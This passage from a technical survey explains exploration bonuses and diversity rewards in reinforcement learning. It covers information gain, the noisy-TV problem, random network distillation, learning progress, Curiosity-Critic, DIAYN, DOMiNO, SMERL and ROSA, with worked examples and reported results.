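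### When the beliefs are only approximate

The ceiling on information gain holds only if the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that forgot each coin flip before the next would gain 0.53 bits every time. After 100 flips, it would have been rewarded for 53 bits, even though there is only 1 bit to learn about the coin. Neural networks can forget in a similar way, and VIME's network trains only on a limited store of recent experience.

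The bonus may also never run out if the truth is not among the worlds the agent considers. Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent still believes that it must land heads either 90% or 10% of the time. A few extra heads will make it almost certain of 90%, and a later run of tails will make it almost certain of 10%. Each reversal produces a large change in belief. Over 10,000 flips, the KL divergences would add up to well over 100 bits on average, and the total would keep growing roughly as the square root of the number of flips.

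Approximation can also end exploration too early. If all five predictors had seen the same single flip, they might all predict that the coin always lands heads. Their disagreement and the bonus would then be zero, although the agent had learned only about half of what there was to learn. Pathak and colleagues gave each predictor different starting weights and data to avoid this kind of false agreement, but the variance between a handful of networks may still not match the agent's real uncertainty.

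Some designers therefore do not rely on the bonus shrinking on its own. *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026) rewards its agent for information about hidden features of a game, but also steadily lowers the weight of that bonus from one match to the next.

### Information that changes nothing

Even a perfect measure of information doesn't measure how useful the information is. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* cites Howard's 1966 example that losing all one's money in the stock market and eating whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally probable. An agent that gathers every available bit may spend its whole lifetime gathering irrelevant ones.

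*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* proposes that the designer choose a learning target, meaning some fact about the world that takes few bits to learn and is enough to act well. At the machine with two levers, knowing which lever is better takes at most 1 bit, while knowing both payout probabilities exactly would take infinitely many. The designer can then judge each action by its information ratio:

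(expected loss of reward)² / (information gained about the target)

If this ratio never exceeds Γ and the agent never loses information about the target, its expected total loss over T steps is at most √(Γ × T × bits in the target). For the same Γ and T, the limit for a 100-bit target is ten times the limit for a 1-bit target.

How an agent is rewarded for changing its beliefs also matters. Viteri and colleagues construct cases in which some of these rewards favour the less informative of two options.

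### Making knowledge part of the state

In principle, an agent can explore well without any bonus by treating what it knows as part of its state. At the lever machine, the state becomes the number of wins and losses so far on each lever, so a pull changes the state even though the machine stays the same. Researchers call this enlarged problem a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. To plan in it, the agent works out how each action would change its knowledge and how it would then act on what it had learned.

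The agent then needs no reward beyond the task reward. An informative action has a high expected return because it leads to better decisions later, and *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) points out that no action needs to be labeled "exploration" or "exploitation". Amin and colleagues call this approach deliberate exploration and list it separately from bonuses.

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell illustrate the value of information with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating the weed gives a reward of 21 per step. With probability 0.1, a nearby bush provides 150 per step, and otherwise it provides nothing. Moving between the plants carries a penalty of 5. The discount factor is 0.95, so a steady reward of r per step is worth r/0.05, or 20r.

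Eating the weed forever is worth 420. Going to the bush and staying there whatever the learner finds is worth −5 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 3,000 = 280. A learner that compares only these fixed plans stays on the weed and never learns what the bush holds, even though its probabilities are correct.

A perfect planner considers a third possibility, which is to try the bush and go back if it is empty. From the bush, before the first bite, this is worth

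0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × (0 − 5 × 0.95 + 0.95² × 420) ≈ 637

From the weed, going is worth −5 + 0.95 × 637 ≈ 600, so the caterpillar should go. The advantage over 420 comes entirely from being able to change its plan after seeing the bush.

### Value of information and value of opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of any situation into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the agent's physical position would be worth given only its initial beliefs. The value of information is the amount its experience adds to or subtracts from that. For a caterpillar at the bush, the value of opportunity is 637. If it finds food, its situation is worth 3,000, so the value of information is 2,363. If it finds nothing, its best option is to go back to the weed, which is worth 394, so the value of information is −243.

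The negative figure means that the world has turned out worse than the caterpillar expected, not that the caterpillar would be better off not knowing. The definition includes both how useful the knowledge is and whether the news is good or bad, and only averaging over the possible discoveries separates the two. A caterpillar told the truth about the bush while still on the weed could expect 0.1 × 2,845 + 0.9 × 420 = 662.5 instead of 600. The answer is therefore worth 62.5 on average, which is the average loss from the wasted trips it would avoid.

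The split helps designers identify what an added reward term stands for. A reward for being close to a goal corrects the agent's view of its opportunities, while an information-gain bonus stands in for the value of information. Lidayan and colleagues also group entropy bonuses and rewards for learning distinct skills with information-gain bonuses, because they treat both as aids to exploration. Their classification does not cover rewards for variety that a designer wants for its own sake.

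The caterpillar example also shows that an action's information gain can differ greatly from its value. The caterpillar's uncertainty about the bush is 0.47 bits, and one bite removes all of it. If the bush could provide at most 15 per step, the bite would still yield 0.47 bits, but the bush could not be better than the weed, whatever the bite revealed. The bite is also not worth taking if the caterpillar cares little about the future. With a discount factor of 0.5, trying the bush is worth about 14 and staying on the weed is worth 42, so a perfect planner never tries the bush.

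### A substitute for planning

Most agents cannot plan for how their actions will change what they know, because there are too many possible states of knowledge. After 20 pulls, there are 1,771 possible records of wins and losses with two levers and about 69 billion with ten. *Better Optimism By Bayes* describes methods that approximate this planning, but they take a lot of computation.

The learner that compares fixed plans undervalues the bush because it ignores its own ability to change course. An exploration bonus for the first bite could make up for this by closing the gap between 280 and 420. Since the bite yields 0.47 bits and its bonus is discounted by one step, the weight would have to exceed about 314 units of reward per bit. This weight depends on the rewards, the probabilities and the discount factor as well as the information gained, so finding it takes much of the planning that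 the bonus was meant to replace.

After that bite, the learner knows what the bush holds, so comparing fixed plans gives the right answer and it no longer needs the bonus. An exploration bonus therefore has a natural end, because the error it corrects disappears as the agent learns. The ideal end may come even earlier, since a perfect planner stops exploring once the remaining information is worth less than the reward it would give up to get it, however many bits are left.

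## Prediction-error bonuses and the noisy-TV problem

An information-gain bonus requires the agent to track its own uncertainty, which takes a lot of computation in all but the simplest worlds. It takes less computation to have the agent predict its next observation and use the size of its error as the bonus. Unfamiliar places tend to produce large errors, which shrink as the agent learns what to expect there. But some observations stay unpredictable however much the agent learns, and the agent keeps receiving a bonus for them.

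### Surprise that never runs out

Schmidhuber (2010) describes an agent from 1990 whose bonus was proportional to its prediction errors. The weakness of this bonus, as Schmidhuber wrote in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), is that an agent in a partly random world will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable.

One common measure of error is surprisal, −log₂ q, where q is the probability the agent gave to what it then observed. An observation that the agent considered certain has a surprisal of zero, and one that it gave a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. If p(x) is the true probability of each possible observation x and q(x) is the agent's prediction, the average surprisal is

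−Σ p(x) log₂ q(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x))

On the right, the sum without q is the entropy of the transition, which depends only on the world. The other sum is the KL divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities, which is zero once the predictions are right. The bonus therefore settles at the entropy of the transition even with unlimited experience, as Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues point out in *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2023).

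Suppose an agent flips a fair coin that it believes will land heads 90% of the time. Its average surprisal is 1.74 bits, which falls to 1 bit as it learns the true odds. From then on, every flip earns the agent a bonus of 1 bit, even though the information gain is zero. Using squared error instead doesn't help, because an agent that predicts 0.5 when each outcome is either 0 or 1 has an error of 0.25 every time.

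A small bonus that continues indefinitely can be worth more than a large one collected once. With a discount factor of 0.99, flipping the coin on every step is worth 100 bits. Suppose the agent could collect 20 bits of surprise on reaching a room 30 steps away. Walking there and then back to the coin is worth only about 70 bits, so the agent does better by staying at the coin. A television attracts the agent much more strongly, since a screen of 1,000 independent black or white pixels gives 1,000 bits per step. This is the noisy-TV problem, and it is why the surprise-seeking agents of Viteri and colleagues chose a random display over an informative inspection.

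### Ignoring what the agent cannot affect

One possible fix is to remove irrelevant noise before measuring the error. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent will never predict the position of every leaf, so its error in predicting pixels stays high, even though the leaves don't affect it.

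They therefore trained a network to infer the agent's action from the observations before and after it. The network summarises each observation as a list of numbers, called features. The leaves don't help identify the action, so training doesn't favour features that record them. A second network predicts the next observation's features from the current features and the action, and its squared error is the bonus.

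Pathak and colleagues tested this in a video-game maze of nine rooms, where the only task reward was for finding a vest. They replaced 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The agent with learned features still got a perfect score, while an agent that predicted raw pixels did much worse than it had without the noise.

The features can leave out things that could affect the agent. For example, Pathak and colleagues want them to include a vehicle driven by someone else, but the network may be able to identify the agent's own action without encoding the vehicle.

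Features learned by identifying the agent's actions can also capture noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent can switch on itself. If the agent has a remote control, identifying the action "change channel" requires detecting that the channel has changed. The network summarises each observation separately, so its features have to record something about which channel is showing. Because the next channel is random, the error in predicting it never goes away.

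### A television in a maze

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built this case in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, after training agents on prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments, most of them video games. The agents outscored a random agent in about 70% of 48 Atari games, although they weren't trained on the score. One reason was that losing a life sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict, so they learned to stay alive. Noise did not trap the agents in these games, so Burda and colleagues designed an environment where it might.

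One experiment used a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. It received a task reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Thirty-two copies of the maze ran in parallel to collect experience. Agents trained only on the task reward never found the goal, while agents that also had a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

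Burda and colleagues then added a television to the maze, along with an action that switched it to a random channel. The television drastically slowed learning, both with the features of Pathak and colleagues and with those of a network with fixed random weights. In some long runs, however, the agents eventually reached the goal consistently. They were training on the sum of the bonus and the task reward, so an agent that happened to find the goal had the task reward as an incentive to return.

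### Four sources of prediction error

A second 2018 paper, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues), lists four reasons why a prediction can be wrong. An exploration bonus needs only the error that comes from having seen too few similar examples, because that part reflects epistemic uncertainty.

Random network distillation replaces the prediction problem with one that has no randomness. It uses two networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation into a list of numbers with no useful meaning. The predictor network trains on the agent's observations to produce the same numbers, and the bonus is the squared difference between the two outputs. The predictor should do well on observations like those it has trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones.

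| Source of error | What goes wrong | Effect of random network distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | The predictor has seen few similar examples | Keeps this error as the bonus |
| Randomness | The correct answer varies by chance | Removes it, because the target gives each observation one fixed answer |
| Unsuitable model | The predictor lacks information or is too simple | Removes it, because the designer can choose a target that the predictor is able to match |
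| Imperfect training | Training fails to find the best available predictor | Does not remove it |

In principle, a predictor could learn to copy the target network exactly, and the bonus would then vanish even in places the agent had never been. To test whether this happens, Burda and colleagues trained predictors on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit. The error on new images of that other digit was high when the predictor had seen few examples and fell with more, so the predictor had not copied the target exactly.

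"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" also compares its method with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation, keeping the rest of the agent the same. On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with random network distillation finished with an average score of 8,152. The agent that predicted the next observation scored 400, well below the 2,497 of an agent with no bonus.

That agent had run into a version of the noisy-TV problem. To make the game less predictable, the experimenters set it to sometimes repeat the agent's previous action. An agent at the edge of a room therefore could not predict whether its next step would take it into the next room. It ended up going back and forth between two rooms, and its prediction error never went away. But the same bonus was useful on Venture, where it raised the score from zero to 1,712, close to the 1,859 that random network distillation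 achieved.

Random network distillation handles a coin flip because the predictor soon learns the target output for heads and for tails. TV static is harder because each screen has a fixed target output but may never appear twice. The predictor can keep making errors on new screens even though the agent has nothing to learn from them.

### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's own solution was to reward the agent for getting better at predicting. An agent that already knows a coin is fair cannot get better at predicting its flips, so it should receive no reward for watching them. He tested this in a small world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random. One network predicted the reactions, another estimated how reliable those predictions were, and the agent received a reward when the estimated reliability improved. Its error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than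 with random exploration, because it soon concentrated on states where it could still learn.

Researchers now call this reward learning progress. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) defines it as

log (probability of the observation after learning from it) − log (probability before learning from it)

For a coin, this bonus fades if the agent keeps a proper tally. Suppose it estimates the probability of heads as (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). The first flip raises the probability of whichever side came up from 1/2 to 2/3, which earns 0.42 bits. After 100 flips, half of them heads, the next flip earns 0.014 bits. After 10,000 flips, again half of them heads, the next earns 0.00014 bits.

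These rewards are always positive because the agent measures its improvement on the same flip it has just learned from. This matters more for an agent whose estimate never converges. If it moves its estimate 1% of the way towards each new outcome, it receives at least 0.014 bits per flip on average, forever, which is about a seventieth of what it would receive for surprisal.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* avoids the problem by using observations that the model has not trained on yet. A separate network estimates the average error that the previous version of the model would have made, and the bonus is that estimate minus the current version's error. If an observation is pure noise, the two errors are equal on average and cancel out. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the bonus is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

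The older objection to rewarding learning progress is that it takes too much computation. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure it, and Burda and colleagues also considered such methods hard to scale. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* finds a related obstacle for models that learn from the sequence they are reading without changing their weights. Their prediction errors alone generally cannot provide this reward, because it requires the model to predict an observation again after seeing it.

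Learning progress also gives no reward for something the agent could learn but has not yet begun to understand. Schmidhuber saw this as partly an advantage, because he wanted the agent to master the easy parts of its world before the hard ones. But the agent may abandon a hard part just before it would have started to improve.

### Subtracting the randomness

Another repair is to estimate how random each outcome is and subtract that from the error. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, trained a network to predict both the next observation and the variance of its own error. In the simplest form, the bonus is

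squared error − predicted variance

For a known fair coin, both terms are 0.25 and the bonus is zero.

They tested this with televisions that the agent could switch on. In two grid worlds, one of the agent's actions filled about half of its next observation with random values. An agent with an ordinary prediction-error bonus then visited far fewer states, but the agent that subtracted the variance was hardly affected. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, an action replaced the next frame with an unrelated photograph. The television trapped agents using random network distillation and agents using the features of Pathak and colleagues, and the subtraction method did better than both. But without the television, both did better than the subtraction method.

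The subtraction can also remove error that the agent could have learned to avoid. The network trains to minimise

squared error/(2 × predicted variance) + ½ ln (predicted variance)

If the average squared error is e, this loss is smallest when the predicted variance equals e, whatever the cause of the error. If a network keeps failing at a learnable task, its predicted variance can therefore rise to match the error, as if the task were random, and the bonus disappears. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a clean separation between learnable error and randomness, and warn that the variance estimates are unreliable in unfamiliar territory, where exploration most depends on them.

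The Atari game Bank Heist, in which a getaway car robs banks in mazes, contains a natural noisy TV. Whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back, the banks reappear in random places. An ordinary curious agent drove in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also could not predict. It scored highly because banks sometimes reappeared right on top of the car. The agent that subtracted the variance from its prediction error covered more of the maze but scored less, so a high task reward is not always evidence of good exploration.

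### Making sense of the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues avoid estimating the randomness. They give the example of a player who bets that a hidden die will land on six and loses. The player could not have predicted the loss, but can work out afterwards that the die must have landed on a number from one to five. If the player knows the rules, that fact fully explains the loss, so repeating the bet would teach them nothing more.

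Their agent does something similar. After each step, one network takes the outcome and produces a summary of what chance contributed. Another network reconstructs the outcome from the previous state, the action and this summary. If the reconstruction is wrong, the agent has more to learn about how its world works, and it receives a bonus.

The summary could defeat the purpose by copying the outcome, which would make every reconstruction perfect. The bonus therefore has a second part, which is larger when the summary contains anything the agent could have predicted from the state and action. For a coin flip, the summary can be "heads", which the agent could not have predicted, so both parts of the bonus are zero. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the bonus vanishes once training reaches its optimum, provided the networks can represent the truth.

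They added this to BYOL-Explore, an existing curiosity method, and trained both versions in a maze without any task reward. In one test, the agent could fill its view with random pixels by doing nothing. The original agent chose that action endlessly, and an agent using random network distillation also did much worse. The modified agent explored as well as it had without noise. On Montezuma's Revenge with randomly repeated actions, it found most of the rooms using only its bonus, while the original agent made almost no progress.

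Jarrett and colleagues also report much higher scores on Bank Heist, but this is weaker evidence because Mavor-Parker and colleagues had shown that an agent can score well there while hardly exploring. The method is also limited by its reliance on a separate network to detect whether the summary contains predictable information. That network can underestimate how much there is, so the method could mistake a subtle pattern for chance.

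### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, begin with the total improvement in an agent's predictions of everything it has observed so far. Suppose the model's error on one observation is 5 when the agent first makes it, and later training lowers the error to 4, then 2, then 1. The improvements are 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 4. This is the error at the time of the visit minus the error at the end of training. The same cancellation works for every observation, so the ideal bonus for a visit is

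current error − error at the end of training

The agent does not know its final error in advance. Assuming it will be zero gives the plain prediction-error bonus, and using the error right after the next update gives a one-step version of learning progress. Bhaskara and Wang instead train a second network, the critic, to predict the error that remains after each update. The critic only has to learn how hard each place is to predict, which is easier than predicting what the agent will see there.

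They tested this on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each of which shows the agent a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell always shows the same pattern. In the right half, every visit produces a new random pattern. The agent starts on the noisy side of the border. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured the model's average error on the learnable cells, where guessing 0.5 for every pixel would give an error of 7.07. The results are averages over five runs:

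| Bonus | Final error on learnable cells | Share of late training spent in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Random network distillation, given the pixels | 6.84 | 1.3% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32.2% |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Random network distillation, given the cell's position | 2.22 | 52.8% |
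| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic, told the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

The two results for random network distillation show how much its success depends on the predictor's input. With the cell's position as input, the method worked like a count of visits and did slightly better than random movement. When the input was pixels, every visit to the noisy half produced a new input, and the method did almost as badly as plain prediction error.

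The critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps. The model's error fell below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for the better version of random network distillation and 34,400 for one-step improvement.

Time spent in the learnable half does not fully explain these results. Bhaskara and Wang attribute the poor result for visit counts to time wasted in the noisy half, but the randomly moving agent spent even more time there late in training and still learned much more. An agent with a simpler critic, which kept a separate estimate for each cell, reached an error of 1.91 while spending only 32% of late training among the learnable cells.

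The experiment was also small. Random movement works well on an open grid where the learnable half is next to the starting point, but it would do much worse in a maze. Bhaskara and Wang left out ensembles, which need several models, and have not yet tested their method on game images or simulated robots. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* still describes robust exploration near a noisy TV as an open problem.

### A lasting preference for noise

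Under a plain prediction-error bonus, even a fully informed agent receives the entropy of every transition as reward, so it has a lasting reason to seek out noise. The bonus persists like a diversity reward, but it doesn't make the agent's behaviour more varied. It rewards randomness in what the agent observes, and the agent can keep collecting it by pressing the same button on the TV's remote control.

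## Rewards for diversity and why they are meant to last

Diversity rewards are designed to last, whereas a prediction-error bonus can last unintentionally. A diversity reward can depend on how random the agent's actions are, how easily an observer could tell its behaviours apart, or the distance between several policies.

### The entropy bonus

Researchers usually write the weight of the entropy bonus, which rewards random choices, as α instead of β. At a machine with several levers, the agent maximises

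Σ p × reward − α Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of pulling each lever. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one lever to another must leave this total unchanged. Extra probability on a lever changes the total at the rate reward − α ln p − α, so that rate must be the same for every lever. Solving for p shows that p is proportional to exp(reward/α).

Suppose two levers give rewards of 1 and 0.9, and α = 0.1. The agent is then e, or about 2.72, times as likely to pull the better lever as the worse one, so it pulls the worse one 1/(1 + 2.72), or about 27%, of the time. This is the best policy for an agent that knows both rewards exactly, so more experience won't change it. On average, the agent gives up 0.027 of task reward per pull and receives 0.058 for its entropy. In a million pulls, it chooses the worse lever about 269,000 times. UCB1, whose bonus is meant only for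 exploration, chose the worse lever about 2,500 times when the gap between the levers was the same.

With α = 1 the agent pulls the worse lever 48% of the time, but with α = 0.01 it does so about once in 22,000 pulls. Multiplying all the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing α by ten, so a value of α that suits one task may not suit another.

Entropy also doesn't depend on whether the extra options are any good. If the machine had 10,000 more levers that paid nothing, an agent with α = 0.1 would rarely pull any particular one, but together they would account for a quarter of its pulls.

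Random actions don't necessarily produce diverse behaviour, either. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, trained agents to cross an open square to a goal in the opposite corner. When they used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with an entropy bonus, each step was somewhat random, but nearly all the paths followed the same straight line.

### Skills that an observer can tell apart

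Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, reward differences in the states an agent reaches rather than in its actions. In their example, an observer can't tell how hard a robot arm is squeezing a cup if the cup doesn't move, so varying the force adds no visible variety.

Their method, DIAYN, trains one policy to perform several skills. At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill number z at random and gives it to the policy, which keeps it until the episode ends. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state s and estimates the probability q(z|s) that skill z is running. The reward is

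ln q(z|s) − ln p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill. With five equally likely skills, the agent receives nothing when the discriminator does no better than chance, 0.92 when it gives the right skill a probability of one half, and 1.61 when it is certain. The reward therefore tends to rise as the skills separate, whereas an exploration bonus falls as the agent learns. A fully informed agent could go on earning 1.61 per step.

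Subtracting ln p(z) matters when the agent can end an episode, although it doesn't change which skills are easiest to recognise. Without the subtraction, the reward could never be positive, so the agent would do best to end the episode as soon as possible.

DIAYN also includes an entropy bonus, so that each skill acts as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable. This pushes the skills away from each other, because a random step could take a skill into states that another skill visits, where the discriminator might misidentify it. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that for two skills on a square grid, splitting the grid into halves, with each skill visiting its own half evenly, is optimal without the entropy bonus and close to optimal with it.

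DIAYN needs no task reward. Using this method, a simulated two-legged cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. But the discriminator can tell two skills apart with certainty even when they differ only slightly, and then making them more different earns no more reward. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) identifies another weakness. It proves that DIAYN's objective is a convex function of how often a skill visits each state, so it can have several separate peaks. Training may stop at a low peak, depending on where it started, so the method can't guarantee the most diverse set of skills.

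### Pushing policies apart

DOMiNO combines diversity with a task. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, train a set of policies to solve

maximise the diversity of the set, subject to: task reward of each policy ≥ c × best task reward

With c = 0.9, every policy has to get at least 90% of the best policy's task reward. The first policy trains only on the task reward, and its performance provides the estimate of the best policy's reward. For each other policy, the program raises the weight of the task reward when the policy falls below this threshold and lowers it when the policy is above.

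To measure diversity, DOMiNO describes each moment by a list of features φ, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The average of these features over a policy's long-run behaviour is ψ. Policy i then receives the diversity reward

φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)

where j is the policy whose average is closest to its own, and the dot means multiplying matching features and adding the results.

Suppose the features record whether each foot of a two-legged robot is on the ground. Under policy i, the left foot is down 80% of the time and the right foot 30%, while under its nearest neighbour each foot is down half the time. The difference is (0.3, −0.2), so policy i receives 0.3 for each moment on the left foot alone and −0.2 for each moment on the right foot alone. It learns to stand on the left foot alone more often, which widens the gap and increases the reward for doing so.

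This repulsive reward never stops pushing the policies apart. Zahavy and colleagues therefore offer a second version, modelled on the forces that hold atoms at a fixed spacing. It multiplies the repulsive reward by

1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³

where ℓ is the distance to the nearest policy and ℓ₀ is a distance the designer chooses. At half the chosen distance, the factor is 0.875. At the chosen distance it is zero, and the policy can concentrate on the task. Beyond that distance it is negative and pulls the policies back together.

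A diversity requirement can therefore last without constantly changing the agent's incentives. Even when its reward is zero, it differs from an exploration bonus, because the reward would return if two policies became more alike, even though neither had anything new to learn. An exploration bonus that had run out would stay at zero.

*DGPO* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) also sets a minimum distance between policies, but its agent receives only the diversity reward while the policies are closer than that. Once they are far enough apart, the task reward switches on. The diversity reward returns whenever the task reward exceeds a target, so the incentive for diversity continues after the minimum has been met.

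With c = 0.9, a simulated walker in DOMiNO's experiments learned ten ways to stand. It stood on both legs or on either one, lifted the free leg forwards or backwards, spread its legs, and stamped. Lowering c allowed more variety. Adding the two rewards with a fixed weight instead tended to produce walkers that either stood poorly in many different ways or stood well with little variety.

### Why variety is useful after learning

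One reason to want variety is that conditions may change after training. Kumar and colleagues compare this to crossing a forest. If a tree falls across the shortest path, someone who remembers other paths can still get through.

Another reason to reward diversity is that a task may have several acceptable answers. Chen and colleagues distinguish tasks with more than one best solution, such as a maze with two equally short routes, from tasks where a slightly worse solution is good enough. In either case, the designer may want the alternatives because they make a game opponent less predictable or a conversation less monotonous.

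Varied behaviours can also help with later tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues took the DIAYN skill that scored best on a task and kept training it on the task reward. Simulated robots learned faster this way than from random starting weights. In another experiment, a second policy learned to choose which skill to run for the next 10 or 100 steps. It got the cheetah over hurdles and a four-legged robot through a series of waypoints.

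Robustness doesn't always require several policies. Zahavy and colleagues (2021) prove that a single cautious policy can do as well as any set when an opponent can choose any task reward up to a certain size and the agent then picks its best policy for that reward. This result depends on the opponent having such a wide choice of rewards. If the only possible changes are that a tree blocks the left path or the right path, a set with one policy for each path always includes one that works, while a single policy that ignores the tree and chooses a path at random may fail.

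### Tests under changed conditions

Kumar and colleagues' method, SMERL, adds DIAYN's reward to the task reward, but only when a policy's return is close to the best known. The researchers trained five policies on each of three simulated robots, then put an obstacle in the way, pushed on a joint, or switched off some motors. They tried each policy once in the changed environment and kept the one that did best.

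SMERL was at least as robust as soft actor-critic in all these tests, whether soft actor-critic had one policy or five. The five-policy comparison shows that the advantage did not come only from having more policies. Under the largest changes, every method failed in most environments.

The results for a cheetah running to a goal while a force acts on one joint show how much the choice of policy can matter. Returns closer to zero are better:

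| Force | Policy that was best without the force | Best of the five policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −72 | −72 |
| 100 | −84 | −84 |
| 300 | −424 | −223 |
| 500 | −670 | −284 |
| 700 | −914 | −770 |
| 900 | −1,283 | −1,238 |

Variety helped most with a force of 300 or 500. Smaller forces hardly mattered, and at 900 none of the policies coped.

DOMiNO's tests ran each of ten policies for ten trials in the new conditions to find the best one. Under small changes, the chosen policy did about as well as a single policy trained only on the task. Under larger changes, it got 1.5 to 2 times as much reward. DOMiNO had 100 trial runs before the final measurement, so the comparison shows the benefit of a varied set when its policies can be tested first.

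More recent work suggests that the quality of the policies matters as much as their number or variety. In *AutoQD*, Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025) built a large collection of policies for a two-legged walker, comparing them by how often they visit each combination of state and action. They then changed the friction of the ground or the mass of the robot and tested the best policy from AutoQD's collection against the best from SMERL's. Over the range of friction levels, AutoQD had a total score of 1,430 and SMERL had 496. Over the range of masses, the scores were 296 and 71.

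But another of the methods, DvD-ES, scored 1,204 on friction even though its collection amounted to only about 1.1 distinct behaviours by Hedayatian and Nikolaidis's measure, compared with 5.5 for SMERL. These scores add up the reward under all conditions, so a method also scores higher if its policy is better to begin with.

In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) used a method called URSA to teach a real four-legged robot a wide range of gaits from five hours of walking. They then disabled single joints or whole legs and searched for a gait that still worked. URSA beat both a robot with a single gait and DOMiNiC, which learns eight near-optimal gaits, in five of nine simulated damage scenarios and three of five real ones. The real-world results come from only two runs.

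In simulation, Grillotti and colleagues found that DOMiNiC's smaller set of strong gaits was more useful than URSA's wider range when the damage was worst and whole legs failed. URSA did better with damage to upper-leg joints.

An agent that keeps training after its environment changes may need variety for another reason. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a simulated four-legged robot on ground whose friction changes, and finds that a collapse in task reward is associated with a collapse in the randomness of the robot's actions. Lasting randomness would help the robot explore after future changes, because a nearly deterministic policy tries few new actions and would be slow to discover what works on a new surface.

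### Diversity as a response to uncertain rewards

In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues argue that varied behaviour is the rational response when the task reward is uncertain, and they reject adding a reward for diversity. Eysenbach and Levine made a related argument in 2019, showing that training with an entropy bonus is optimal for certain problems with uncertain or variable rewards.

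GX-Chen and colleagues replace the single task reward with a probability distribution over possible reward functions. For each prompt, the agent draws n answers independently from the same policy. The program scores the set under each reward function by its best answer, then averages over the reward functions:

objective = average over reward functions R of the expected value of max(R(answer 1), …, R(answer n))

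They call this family of objectives ROSA, for "Randomized Objectives, Set Actions".

Suppose half of all users want answer A and half want answer B, but the prompt doesn't reveal which. If the agent gives A with probability p and draws two answers, the chance that at least one satisfies the user is

½[1 − (1 − p)²] + ½[1 − p²]

This chance is 0.5 if the agent always gives the same answer and reaches its maximum of 0.75 when p = ½. With a single draw, the chance would be 0.5 for every p, so the agent would have no reason to mix. It would also have no reason to mix if a single reward function accepted both answers, because every draw would be correct. The variety comes from combining several reward functions with several draws.

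The same reasoning applies to m equally likely reward functions that each accept a different answer. The chance of satisfying reward function i is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, which rises more and more slowly as pᵢ increases, so it is best to spread probability evenly. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that for any n of at least two, the unique best policy gives each answer a probability of 1/m.

If the reward functions are not equally likely, the best policy depends on how many answers the agent draws. Suppose 80% of users want A and 20% want B. The agent should give A 80% of the time when it draws two answers, 67% when it draws three and 55% when it draws eight. With three draws, the probabilities are proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2, which is the rule Eysenbach and Levine found for the cookie hidden in one of two jars.

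Less popular answers can disappear. If 60% of users want A, 30% want B and 10% want C, the formula gives C a probability of zero with two or three draws. With four draws, the probabilities of A, B and C are 51%, 38% and 11%.

GX-Chen and colleagues say that this diversity does not reduce expected reward. That is true when the reward functions are equally likely, but the formula implies a reduction when they are not. In the 80:20 case, always answering A satisfies 80% of users. Drawing two answers from the best policy for n = 2 satisfies 84%, but a user who sees only one of them is satisfied 68% of the time.

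The benefit therefore depends on someone trying several answers and keeping the best, as in SMERL's tests. SMERL's training goal has the same structure, except that it considers the worst of the changed environments, whereas ROSA averages over reward functions. As with the jars, an agent that remembered its first answer would do better than one that chose randomly each time. It could give A and then B, which would satisfy every user in the 50:50 example, compared with 75% for random answers.

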